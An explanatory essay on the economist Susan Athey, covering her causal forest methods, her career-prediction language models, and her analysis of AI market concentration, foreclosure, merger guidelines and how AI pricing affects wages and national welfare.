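# Susan Athey on the economics of machine learning and AI competition

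## Susan Athey's career and her machine-learning methods

Susan Athey is an American economist who studies digital markets and the statistics of cause and effect. She is The Economics of Technology Professor at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. In 2007 she became the first woman to win the John Bates Clark Medal, which the American Economic Association gives to economists under forty, and in 2023 she was the association's president. She adapts machine learning, the family of techniques behind modern AI, so that economists can estimate how a policy affects different people. With the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton, she also studies what happens to prices, wages and national income when a few firms control the supply of AI.

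Athey came to AI through her work on auctions and search engines. Her early research was on economic theory and markets such as timber sales, and she helped British Columbia's forest ministry design its auction-based pricing system (Stanford GSB, *Susan Athey*). From 2008 to 2013 she was Microsoft's chief economist, as a consultant, while the company was developing its search engine Bing. She later helped found Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and became one of its first associate directors. She left that role in 2022 to become chief economist of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which brings federal cases against monopolies and harmful mergers (Stanford HAI, *Technology Economist Susan Athey Adds DOJ Role to Her Multidimensional Career*, 2022). She worked on the division's new merger guidelines, left in 2024, and is now a senior fellow at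 HAI.

Athey's views on competition in AI carry weight partly because few people who write about the subject have worked both for a large platform company and for the agency that takes such companies to court. That history is also a reason to read them with some care, since Microsoft competes with Google, Amazon and Apple in several of the markets she discusses, and her connection with it outlasted her job as chief economist. Her curriculum vitae from about 2021 lists consulting for Microsoft from 2007 to 2016 and a visiting post at its research arm until 2018. It also lists five companies on whose boards she then sat: the travel site Expedia, the online lender LendingClub, the payments firm Ripple, and Rover and Turo, which run marketplaces for pet care and car rental. Her current Stanford biography mentions board service at "multiple private and public technology firms" without naming them.

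These ties do not establish a bias, and her analysis does not always favour Microsoft. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) list the distribution channels through which established firms could hold back AI newcomers. The list includes mobile operating systems and productivity software, which is one of Microsoft's main businesses.

The central idea in their paper is market power, which is a firm's ability to keep its price above the competitive level without losing so many customers that the higher price becomes unprofitable. Saying that an AI supplier's market power harms workers means comparing the wages they earn with the wages they would have earned if AI were priced lower, and nobody observes those other wages. Athey's statistical work is about comparisons of this kind, though on a smaller scale.

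### Why a good prediction can be a bad guide to action

At Microsoft, Athey found Bing's engineers running thousands of randomised tests at once (Miller, 2022, *Pioneering Tech Economist Susan Athey Joins Federal Antitrust Team*). Each test showed different versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compared the results. An economist at the time might run one experiment a year. Economists also tended to look down on machine learning, which they saw as, in her words, "a mechanical exercise to separate cats from dogs". She thought the computing methods could be useful if somebody rebuilt them to answer a different question.

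Athey's *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (2018) uses hotel prices to show why a model that predicts well can still mislead someone making a decision. Hotels charge more when they expect to be full, so in past data high prices go with high occupancy. A model trained on those data will predict occupancy well, and a guest can safely use it to judge whether a hotel is likely to be full. But an owner who raises prices because the model links them to fuller hotels will lose guests. The model captures how prices and occupancy moved together under the old pricing policy, while the owner needs to know how occupancy will respond to a new one.

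Economists put that second question in terms of two possible outcomes for each person. Let Y(1) be the outcome if the person receives some treatment, such as a training course or a reminder, and Y(0) the outcome if the same person does not. Let X stand for the person's recorded traits. The treatment effect for people with traits x is then

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the average difference the treatment makes among people of that description. Nobody is ever both treated and untreated, so no dataset contains the difference itself for any individual. Ordinary machine learning depends on checking predictions against known answers, and here there are no known answers to check against. What an experiment does offer is a comparison of averages: if chance alone decided who was treated, the gap between treated and untreated people with the same traits estimates τ(x).

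Take an invented job-training programme that serves two groups of equal size.

| Group | In work after a year, no training | In work after a year, with training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Recently laid off | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

A predictive model would correctly identify the long-term unemployed as the people with the worst prospects, and an agency with 1,000 places on the course might well give them all to that group. That would get about 20 extra people into work, compared with about 150 if the places went to the recently laid off. Predicting who will struggle does not show who would benefit from the course, though there may still be good reasons to help the worst-off first.

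### Causal trees and causal forests

In the example, the two groups were known in advance. When a study records fifty traits, nobody knows which ones matter, and a researcher who tries every subgroup will find some that seem important by chance. In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2016), Athey and Guido Imbens, a Stanford colleague who later shared a Nobel prize for work on causal inference, proposed a disciplined way to search for the subgroups that matter. Their method, the causal tree, modifies the decision tree, an algorithm that splits a sample in two by some trait and keeps splitting the parts until it reaches small groups called leaves.

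An ordinary decision tree splits a sample where outcomes differ most, whereas a causal tree splits it where treatment effects differ most. Suppose 4,000 people join a trial of the training programme, half from each work-history group, and a lottery gives half of them the course. The course raises the share who find work by 2 percentage points in one group and 15 in the other. Half of each group live in a city, where 55% find work without the course, and the rest live in the countryside, where 15% do. The course adds 8.5 points in either place. An ordinary tree would split the sample by location first, because location is the better predictor of who finds work. A causal tree scores each possible split by averaging the squared effects on its two sides. Location scores 8.5², or about 72, and work history scores the average of 2² and 15², or 114.5, so the causal tree splits by work history first.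 The overall average effect is the same for every split, so a higher score means that the effects on the two sides differ more. Athey and Imbens also subtract a penalty for leaves so small or so variable that their estimates would be mostly noise.

An algorithm that searches hundreds of divisions for the largest difference will tend to choose one that chance has exaggerated, and estimating the effect from the same data will repeat the exaggeration. Athey and Imbens therefore use one part of the sample to choose the divisions and a separate part, where a chance pattern would recur only by coincidence, to estimate the effect in each leaf. They call this "honest" estimation.

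Honest trees use fewer people at each step, and in their simulations this raised squared error by 7% to 22%. But the honest trees' 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time, compared with 74% to 84% for trees that used the same data twice. That seems a fair trade for anyone who has to defend a finding about a subgroup. In the training example, using half the sample for the estimates leaves 500 trained and 500 untrained people in each group. If their results match the table, the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 21 points for the recently laid off, and from about −3 to 7 for the long-term unemployed. The course plainly works for the first group, but it may have no effect on the second.

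A single tree still gives everyone in a leaf the same estimate, and a slightly different sample can produce quite different leaves. Stefan Wager and Athey addressed these problems with the causal forest, which they introduced in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2018). A causal forest grows many honest trees, often thousands, each on a random part of the sample. To estimate the effect for a particular kind of person, it averages the estimates from the leaves where that person falls in each tree. Because different trees divide people at different points, the averaged estimates change more gradually from one kind of person to the next.

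Averaging many trees was already a standard way to predict, and Wager and Athey added a theory of the error. They proved that under certain conditions, including honesty, the forest's estimate in a large sample follows a bell curve centred on the true τ(x). Researchers can estimate the spread of that curve from the forest itself by measuring how the estimate changes as each participant drops in and out of the random samples. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error then gives a 95% confidence interval for people with a given set of traits. The guarantee is for large samples, and in some of Wager and Athey's simulations the intervals covered the true value less often than they should have as the number of traits grew.

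### A test with student aid

This matters in practice only if the people at greatest risk often differ from the people a treatment helps most. Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess (2025) studied an experiment with more than 53,000 college students in *Machine learning who to nudge*. American students have to renew their applications for financial aid, and the experiment tested reminders to do so before a non-binding deadline. In one year of the experiment, reminding everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of 37%.

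Athey and her coauthors then asked whom a college should contact if it could remind only half of its students. They tested the common practice of choosing students with the lowest predicted chance of renewing on their own, and the opposite rule of choosing those with the highest. They also used a causal forest to rank students by estimated effect, and built hybrid rules that used the predicted chance of renewing as a guide to the likely effect. Targeting students with the lowest predicted chances was a mistake. Reminders worked best for students with intermediate chances, and the researchers' preferred rule achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everybody. In a college of 10,000 students, reminding all of them would produce about 640 extra early applications, reminding a random half about 320, and reminding the half chosen by this rule about 480.

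This result supports Athey's general point, but prediction still helped. A hybrid did best because a student's chance of renewing is much easier to estimate than the effect of a reminder. The mistake was to assume that a reminder would have a large effect on students with a low chance of renewing. The study tested only one kind of reminder and measured early filing, which is well short of finishing a degree. A different programme could easily have its largest effect on the students least likely to renew.

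The students' data came from an experiment, but economists have no experiment for many of the questions they want to answer. A causal forest can also use ordinary records, but its estimates then rest on the assumption that treatment was as good as random among people with the same recorded traits. For example, the course for the long-term unemployed might be voluntary, and only the third of the group who are unusually determined might sign up. Without the course, 30% of them would have found work, against 15% of the rest. With it, 32% of them do. If the records do not include determination, the forest will estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, when the true effect is 2. More trees would not correct this error, because the forest can adjust only for recorded causes. Data on more people would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

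Causal forests are also hard to apply to economy-wide effects. The method compares treated with untreated people, so it assumes that treating one person doesn't affect the others. If the price of AI changes wages across a whole country, there are no unaffected workers to compare with. Athey uses economic theory to study that question, and a causal forest could at most estimate some of the numbers the theory needs.

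### Language models and working lives

Since about 2022 Athey has also used language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a statistical tool. A language model estimates which word comes next in a text, and a career is also a sequence, made up of occupations instead of words. With 335 possible occupations, the number of possible careers quickly becomes too large for a conventional regression, so economists have usually summarized work histories with a few variables, such as years of experience and the last job held.

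Her group's first model of this kind, CAREER, had the architecture of a language model but a vocabulary made up only of jobs. The group trained it on about 24 million online résumés, then fine-tuned it (continued the training) on smaller government surveys that represent the US population. In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) started instead from Llama-2, a general language model Meta released in 2023. They turned the survey records of about 52,000 workers into résumé-like texts, with one line for each year observed, and fine-tuned Llama-2 to continue such texts. They used the probability that the model gives to the words "nurse practitioners" on the next line as the probability that the person's next job is nurse practitioner.

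The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely jobs the model is still choosing among. Lower is better, and a blind guess among 335 jobs scores 335. The table gives scores for workers held out of the training data, drawn from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and two cohorts of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY), begun in 1979 and 1997.

| Model | PSID | NLSY 1979 | NLSY 1997 |
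|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters, not fine-tuned | 361.74 | 292.35 | 219.56 |
| Simple frequencies of past job changes | 14.65 | 14.26 | 10.05 |
| CAREER | 8.62 | 8.61 | 6.40 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 8.36 | 8.39 | 6.40 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 8.31 | 8.35 | 6.34 |

Without fine-tuning, the smaller Llama-2 did worse than a blind guess on the PSID, partly because it assigned probability to job titles that are not in the survey. With fine-tuning, it beat CAREER, though by only 3% on the PSID and not at all on the youngest cohort. In a July 2026 video for Stanford's business school, which Legge (2026) introduces, Athey calls the model "astoundingly accurate" and better than any other. It did rank first among the models tested, but CAREER had already achieved most of the improvement over simple frequencies. The larger gain may be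 practical, since anyone can download Llama-2, whereas CAREER needed a proprietary collection of résumés.

More survey data also made up for a smaller model. The 7-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on all three surveys together, scored slightly better on each survey than the 13-billion version fine-tuned on that survey alone, although on the PSID the difference could have been due to chance. When Athey and colleagues replaced job titles with arbitrary numbers, the forecasts became much worse, so the model was using the meaning of the titles. Some of the titles were odd. In one version of the paper, "Postmasters and mail superintendents" is the third most common status in the PSID, at nearly 6% of records. That can hardly be literal, and the label was probably taken from one job within a broad category of managers.

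In the video, Athey suggests that such forecasts could help governments plan for disruption if AI replaces jobs. The earlier warning about prediction applies here because the model learned from past careers. It predicts less well even when moved between surveys of the same country. The 7-billion version scored 12.64 on the PSID after fine-tuning only on the 1997 youth cohort, worse than the 8.18 it scored after fine-tuning on the PSID itself. A labour market that AI has reshaped could differ from the training data more than these surveys differ from each other.

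In *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024) use such a model for a harder task than predicting the next event. They estimate how much of the gender wage gap remains between women and men with the same career history. American women earn roughly 80% of what men earn per hour. Estimating the remaining gap is mathematically the same as estimating an average treatment effect. They use CAREER to compress each history into a short list of numbers, which loses information.

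Vafa and colleagues show when the information lost by compressing a worker's history biases the estimate of the unexplained gender pay gap. The bias is the average product of two errors, one in the pay predicted from the compressed history and the other in the predicted probability that the worker is a woman. For example, if the compression drops the timing of years out of work, the estimate will be wrong when timing affects pay and also differs between men and women. Fine-tuning a model only to predict wages can discard a detail that improves its forecasts slightly but differs sharply between men and women, and the resulting bias can be arbitrarily large. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to reduce the bias itself. In tests on partly simulated data, this method estimated the unexplained gap more accurately than standard fine-tuning did.

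On real PSID data, models of this type predicted wages 10% to 15% better than standard econometric models, and full career histories accounted for more of the gender wage gap than the usual summaries do. This shifts some policy attention from how employers set pay for a given career to why men and women have different careers. Employers could still be responsible for part of the gap that career history "explains", because discrimination may keep women out of better-paid tracks.

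## How new AI firms can be shut out of the market

An AI product reaches its users through several layers of supply, known together as the AI stack. The bottom layer is chips, followed by the cloud companies that rent out computing power, the models, the applications that run on the models, and distribution, meaning the phones, browsers and office software through which people find applications. A company that dominates one layer can engage in what economists call foreclosure, which means shutting out rivals in other layers by denying them an input or a route to customers.

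The bottom layers are the most concentrated. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as the leading firms in chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing, where changing supplier can be difficult and expensive. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, report an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

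Athey was less sure about models and data. In a late April 2023 keynote at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, transcribed in the center's publication ProMarket, she asked how many big models there would be and how many would draw on proprietary data such as private text messages. She said that nobody really knew. Proprietary data matters because even a rival that can buy more chips cannot buy data that the owner refuses to sell.

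A year later, Athey's slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for AI Adoption*, described two ways the market could go. In the first, anyone can use open models that are "good enough" once adapted to a task, cloud companies host many competing models, and applications are cheap. In the second, closed models are much better and cost a lot, one general-purpose product dominates, and its owner may sign exclusive deals with firms in other layers. A "usage data flywheel" protects the leader in this second case, because more users supply more data, which improves the product and attracts more users.

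### How a phone can hold back an AI assistant

Suppose a start-up has a better assistant than the one that comes with a phone. A user wants to say, "Move dinner with Ana to Friday and let her know." To do this, the assistant has to use the microphone, read the calendar, change the entry and send a text message. The phone's operating system controls all of those functions, and the company that owns it has its own assistant. That company can refuse the start-up access, grant it a year late, or make the user confirm every step. Without access, the start-up's assistant can only tell the user what to type, even if it is the more capable of the two.

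Some users will give up and go back to the built-in assistant. The start-up then loses the revenue from these users and the data showing what they ask for and where its product fails. After a year or two, the built-in assistant may be the better product, and its owner can truthfully say that customers prefer it.

Athey's remedy is interoperability, the ability of one firm's product to work with another's. On a phone, this would mean giving outside assistants access to the same functions as the built-in one, at the same time and on the same terms. The obvious objection is security. An assistant that can read messages and act inside other apps could do a lot of damage, so a phone company has good reasons to check it first. Regulators enforcing any such rule would have to distinguish real security concerns from excuses, though they will often know less about the phone than the company does.

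The data step is the weakest part of the argument. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission to the Justice Department, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) point out that Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI, yet OpenAI's ChatGPT became by far the most successful chatbot. Korinek and Vipra also doubt that user data is the main thing that improves models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if each extra batch of data adds less than the one before. But an entrant without access to users still loses revenue, even if their data would do little to improve its model.

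An entrant can also lose access after it has found users. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, while keeping its own. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December. In a white paper, ICLE, the centre behind the submission, fairly points out that regulators can let anticompetitive conduct take root if they act late, but can distort a market that is still taking shape if they act early.

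### Buying the tools that let customers switch

Athey worked out much of this reasoning before chatbots became popular. In *Platform Annexation*, Athey and Scott Morton (2021) study businesses that connect two groups, such as riders and drivers, and keep a share of what one side pays the other, called the take rate. The take rate tends to stay low when people use several platforms at once, as drivers do when they have both Uber and Lyft open. Software that compares platforms makes this easier, so a dominant platform has a reason to buy the software and make it worse at comparing.

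In an invented example, advertisers will pay $10 for space on a news site through either of two exchanges. The large exchange keeps $2 and the small one keeps $1. An independent tool would sell the space through the small exchange, leaving the publisher with $9. If the large exchange owns the tool, it can steer the sale to itself, and the publisher gets $8. Few publishers would change their software over a dollar. But once enough sales have moved, the small exchange closes, and the large one can keep $3 or $4.

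Athey and Scott Morton's main example is DoubleClick, whose software helped publishers choose among advertising exchanges. DoubleClick had at least 60% of its market when Google agreed to buy it in 2007. They write that Google later gave its own exchange access to competing bids before that exchange bid, and kept the advertisers from its search business away from rival exchanges.

Antitrust agencies have often worried little about a company buying a supplier, because the merged firm can drop one of two profit margins and charge less. Athey and Scott Morton argue that buying a comparison tool is closer to buying a rival. An independent tool makes money by serving its users, but a platform that owns a tool also considers how it affects the platform's profits.

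Both economists had clients with interests in this area. Athey's included News Corporation, Oracle and Microsoft, and Scott Morton had consulted for Amazon and Apple. Their account of Google has still held up well. In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad software and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products together.

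AI already has tools of this kind. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of models. If a leading model company bought OpenRouter, it would have the same incentive to steer customers that Google had with DoubleClick.

### What happened when Athey took the argument to court

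Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of iPhone apps and its 30% commission on sales. Athey testified for Epic about the cost of switching from an iPhone to an Android phone. That cost mattered because Apple can charge more without losing many customers if switching is expensive.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021) notes that Athey ran no survey, did not try to measure switching costs, and cited only a news article, a European journal and a biography of Steve Jobs. The judge called her "well-intentioned" but her testimony "wholly lacking in an evidentiary basis". The judge also used one of her own ideas against her, finding that "middleware", a term she had used in connection with products that work across different systems, had helped to lower switching costs since the early 2010s.

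Apple had surveys, including one by Google in which 64% of iPhone users said they would not switch because they preferred Apple's system. That does not rule out lock-in, since people may prefer a system partly because they have already learned it and paid for its apps. But Epic had to prove its case, and the judge had warned both sides that she wanted data. She ruled that Epic had failed to show that Apple was a monopolist, though she found that Apple broke California law by stopping developers from telling customers about other ways to pay.

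The criticism seems justified, and it is awkward for an economist known for measuring effects. The same gap could defeat a case about AI assistants. Researchers could fill the gap by offering randomly chosen iPhone users different sums to switch to Android and recording how many accept.

### The 2023 merger guidelines

In the Stigler Center keynote, Athey said that there are only a few workable ways to enter a platform market. An established firm that learns to recognise them can buy each threatening rival while it is small, and may keep its position indefinitely. Merger control can block such a purchase in advance, whereas courts usually act after the damage is done.

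Athey led the Justice Department's work on the 2023 merger guidelines, which explain how the department and the Federal Trade Commission judge mergers. Earlier guidelines dealt mainly with mergers between direct rivals or between a firm and its supplier. In early 2023 she told the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, that many modern deals fit neither description.

Athey's example is Netscape, the web browser that Microsoft defeated in the 1990s. In *The next battleground in antitrust?* (2025), a report from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, she explains what might have happened if Microsoft had bought it instead. A browser was neither a rival operating system nor a part that went into Windows, so the guidelines of the time did not cover such a deal, and the agencies might have allowed it. Microsoft could then have used the browser to stop Apple from growing,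 she said, and could have killed Google too. Presumably, as the web became the main reason to own a computer, a browser that ran badly on Apple's machines would have made them hard to sell. The rest of the scenario can't be tested. The agencies' 2020 guidelines on vertical mergers narrowed the gap by covering products that people use together, but the FTC withdrew from them a year later.

Four of the eleven 2023 guidelines bear most directly on AI. The examples are invented.

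| Guideline | Concern | A deal it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The merged firm could limit access to something its rivals need | A cloud company buys a chip designer that supplies other clouds |
| 6 | The merger could entrench or extend a dominant position | A phone company buys a promising AI assistant |
| 9 | The merger could harm competition between platforms, on a platform, or to replace one | A model company buys a marketplace for models |
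| 11 | Part-ownership could give influence, weaken the will to compete, or reveal secrets | A cloud company takes a minority stake in an AI developer |

The guidelines do not bind judges, and a new administration can replace them, although the FTC's new Republican chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff in February 2025 that the 2023 version remained in effect. A company can also get much of what a merger would provide without a conventional merger. Korinek and Vipra describe how Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in 2024, and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence.

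### Has a new device maker appeared?

In March 2025 Athey told a SIEPR conference that a new entrant in mobile devices was as likely as at any time in 15 years. She said AI firms would want to make a product "that the incumbents will not allow", and that rules to help them were coming too slowly. She saw no way for them to reach customers except through a new device.

Two months later OpenAI agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, so at least one AI company was willing to invest heavily in its own device. But OpenAI said in a court filing in February 2026 that it would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027. It has described the device as a companion to the phone, which leaves Apple and Google with some control over how well it works. Athey's forecast was also modest, because the best odds in 15 years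 could still be poor. Even Microsoft, with all its money, had no measurable share of the smartphone market by 2018.

Her claim that there was no other way looks too strong. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and most of them reached ChatGPT through an ordinary app or website. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Apple's Siri assistant. An AI company can evidently reach many people on existing phones if it needs few of the phone's functions or if the phone's maker chooses it as a partner.

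A US court has made it a little easier for new AI firms to reach users. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier ruled that Google illegally monopolized search, barred the company from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI firms. Google may still pay for placement, but Mehta later imposed a one-year limit on agreements that make its products the default. The ruling does not require Apple to give outside AI assistants access to data such as a user's calendar.

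European rules come closer to what Athey wants. Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms must let other firms' products work with functions of their operating systems. In March 2025 the European Commission told Apple how to open the iPhone to other companies' headphones, watches and similar devices, and Apple challenged the decision in court. In January 2026 the Commission began to set out how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android functions that Gemini uses.

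Dennis Carlton, a University of Chicago economist who spoke on the same panel as Athey, warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and that a country that restrains its AI companies could lose ground to one that does not. Apple has held back or delayed several features in Europe and blames the interoperability rules there, which gives some support to the concern about innovation. But Apple has an interest in making the rules look expensive, so its delays are weak evidence of what compliance costs.

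### How concentrated is the supply of models?

In May 2024, near the end of her time in government, Athey oversaw the programme for a workshop on AI competition held by the Justice Department and Stanford. According to SIEPR's *All eyes on AI* (2024), Jonathan Kanter, then the department's antitrust chief, opened the workshop by saying that AI had no exemption from competition law. The participants agreed that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are important, and several warned that hasty safety rules could suppress them. Some participants had a stake in this, including the French developer Mistral, which releases open models. Athey described a trade-off between safety concerns and the benefits of open models to competition. Korinek and Vipra go further, writing that if open release of very capable models became dangerous, safety would have to take priority over competition.

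In an interview that July, quoted by Manne and colleagues, Athey said that two or three good enough open models might be enough to restrain the companies that charge for theirs. Demirer and colleagues' data from 2025 allow a rough test of this. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability but accounted for less than 30% of use on OpenRouter. Most customers therefore paid about ten times as much for something the benchmarks did not measure, perhaps reliability or habit. Open models may still hold down the prices of closed ones, but evidently not to their own level.

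Other findings in the same study point to strong competition. The number of companies and groups offering models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. The leading model usually kept first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. No single model dominated all uses. Programmers wanted the most capable models, while people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. The data cover businesses and developers who buy models by the unit of text, and OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models, so they are little evidence of how somebody chooses an assistant on a phone. Some of the researchers also work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models.

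Demirer and colleagues report that by late 2025, models that had been state of the art in 2023 cost roughly a thousandth of their original price. Customers benefit from this, but suppliers may still have market power, which depends on how far the price is above the competitive level. If a task costs $10 to supply and sells for $12, and a year later it costs $1 and sells for $3, the price has fallen by 75% while the supplier's margin has risen from 17% of the price to 67%.

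Korinek and Vipra make the main case for expecting concentration. They accept that competition was fierce when they wrote. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of the field a year earlier. But they worry because spending on computing power for a leading model had been growing about threefold a year. If training one costs $1 billion, and customers pay the industry $10 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models, the market can support at most ten companies. If the training cost then triples every year and these payments only double, after three years the figures are $27 billion and $80 billion, enough for only two companies. If demand grew faster than training costs, the market could support more companies, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know which will grow faster. They add that a company with the best internal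 model may build the next one sooner, and so pull further ahead.

The OECD likewise finds real competition among models, but also lasting risks from concentrated inputs and from companies that own several layers of the AI stack. Ownership of several layers looks like the more serious risk for the next few years. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that AI labs will have trouble making lasting profits from models alone, and will look for them in business software that is hard to leave. Demirer and colleagues found that even among firms that use several models, most give more than 90% of their business to one. If these firms come to depend on that one model, today's AI entrants could end up controlling access to customers themselves.

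## What expensive AI does to prices and wages

In January 2025 Athey warned that if antitrust enforcers fail to ensure that AI's benefits reach consumers, "we're going to have riots" (Eichelberger, *Former US DOJ economist Athey warns of 'riots' if antitrust gets AI wrong*, 2025). AI could greatly reduce firms' costs while barely lowering their prices. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would then have lower wages, with little relief from lower prices.

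The model that Athey and Scott Morton presented that September gives the economic reasoning behind this worry. Their paper is now a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. It responds in part to the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that workers can prosper even if the owners of capital get nearly all the cake, because the crumbs from such a huge cake would keep growing. Athey and Scott Morton ask how much workers would benefit from their growing income if the things that capital produces remain expensive.

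### An economy that buys its AI from abroad

Their September 2025 working paper models a small country with two sectors, referred to here as office and care. The office sector has many firms selling slightly different products. At first, both sectors employ skilled and unskilled workers. Then a foreign company offers an AI that lets office firms replace all their unskilled workers, though they still need some skilled ones. The displaced workers all have to find jobs in care, where each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so unskilled wages fall.

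The AI company can charge firms a usage fee for each unit of AI they use and a fixed access fee to use it at all. Both fees leave the country. Office firms also pay a fixed cost at home, such as a licence fee, which goes back to households.

A firm deciding whether to adopt AI looks at its own costs. It has no reason to consider that adoption lowers care workers' wages or sends money abroad in AI fees. The country can therefore end up poorer even if every firm makes a sensible choice.

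Athey and Scott Morton say that "abroad" can also stand for domestic profits that are not widely shared. Suppose a Californian AI company earns $100 from an insurer in Ohio, and the money goes to a few shareholders who buy very little made in Ohio. For workers in Ohio, the effect is much the same as if the $100 had gone overseas. But the money is still part of American national income, the government can tax it, and the shareholders will spend some of it at home. For the United States, then, the model is a better guide to what happens to people who own no AI shares than to the country as a whole.

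The problem differs from what economists call Dutch disease. When a country finds oil, the new industry draws workers away from other sectors, and local services become more expensive. AI instead pushes workers into local services and holds down their pay. Exports may not help much either. If every country adopts the same AI, the world price of call-centre work and similar services could fall, and countries that sold this work would lose income.

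### How fees reduce what a country can buy

A higher usage fee raises an office firm's cost per unit. In the model, firms set prices by adding a fixed percentage to that cost, and the percentage is smaller when customers can easily switch to a rival's product. If the markup is 50%, a fee of $1 per unit adds $1.50 to the price, before any change in wages.

An access fee works differently, because it doesn't change the cost of an extra unit. Each firm has to sell more to cover the fee, so the market supports fewer firms and customers have fewer products to choose from. National income also falls, because the AI fees go abroad and fewer firms pay the domestic licence fee. Lower income reduces spending, so the market supports even fewer firms.

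Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in one formula for welfare, by which they mean the country's real income, or what its income can buy. New welfare divided by old welfare equals

(old unit cost / new unit cost)^a × (F / (F + f))^(a/(s−1)) × (new income / old income)^(1 + a/(s−1)).

Here a is the share of spending that goes to the office sector, and s measures how easily one office product can replace another. F is the domestic fixed cost per firm and f is the access fee. Income has an exponent above 1 because it both pays for what households buy and determines how many firms can survive.

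Suppose households spend half their income on office products (a = 0.5), s = 3, and F = 1. AI cuts unit costs, including the usage fee, from 1 to 0.8. In the first column below, there is no access fee and income stays the same. In the second, the access fee is 0.25 and income falls by 10%.

| Part of the formula | No access fee, same income | Access fee of 0.25, income down 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 1.118 | 1.118 |
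| Access fee | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Income | 1.000 | 0.877 |
| Welfare compared with no AI | about 1.12 | about 0.93 |

The technology and its saving per unit are the same in both cases, but the country ends up 12% better off in one and 7% worse off in the other. The 10% fall in income is an assumption; in a full solution, the model would determine it, along with wages and the number of firms. With the access fee in place, a fall in income of about 4.4% would cancel the whole gain from lower costs.

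Much of the damage comes from lost variety. If the country started with an income of 600 and 100 office firms, income would fall to 540 and the number of firms to 72. Each office product would cost 20% less, but households would have fewer to choose from. In the model, that loss is equivalent to a price rise of about 18%, so the effective price of office products would fall by only 6%. This result depends heavily on how different the products are. With s = 6, which makes them closer substitutes, the same fee and fall in income would leave welfare at about 0.97.

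The model's accounts also don't balance. Neither sector exports anything, so the country has no way to pay for the AI it imports. In the example, households spend their entire income of 540, which is all the money firms receive. The 72 office firms pay 72 in licence fees and 18 in access fees, so at most 450 remains for wages, even before any usage fees. But households get only the 72 in licence fees back, so they need 468 in wages to have an income of 540.

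The country's international payments can balance only if foreigners buy something from it or lend it money. If they bought care, such as through medical tourism, the welfare formula would still hold. But the extra demand could change how far income and wages fall, so predicting the size of those falls requires a version of the paper's model in which international payments balance.

### Double harm in the trade model

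Athey and Scott Morton use the term "double harm" for cases where displaced workers lose when AI arrives and again when its price rises. In most economic models, workers harmed by a new machine benefit when its price rises, because employers then have more reason to hire them.

They first show how this could happen in a simpler model, where the country trades both of its goods at fixed world prices. Consumer prices can't change, so any change in a worker's wage is also a change in the real wage. The sector that can use AI chooses among three production techniques. The table shows the inputs each technique needs to make one unit, where p is the price of AI. The other sector always uses 0.50 units of skilled labour and 0.45 of unskilled labour per unit of output.

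| Technique | Skilled labour | Unskilled labour | AI | Cost if both wages are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 2. Some AI | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.40 + 0.60p |
| 3. Heavy AI | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.50 | 0.60 + 3.50p |

With both wages at 1, firms switch from the first technique to the second when the AI price falls below about 0.333, and to the third when it falls below about 0.276. The second technique relies on skilled workers, so adopting it lowers the unskilled wage. The third uses little labour, most of it unskilled. Once firms have adopted the third, a higher AI price makes them cut back, which hurts unskilled workers more than skilled ones.

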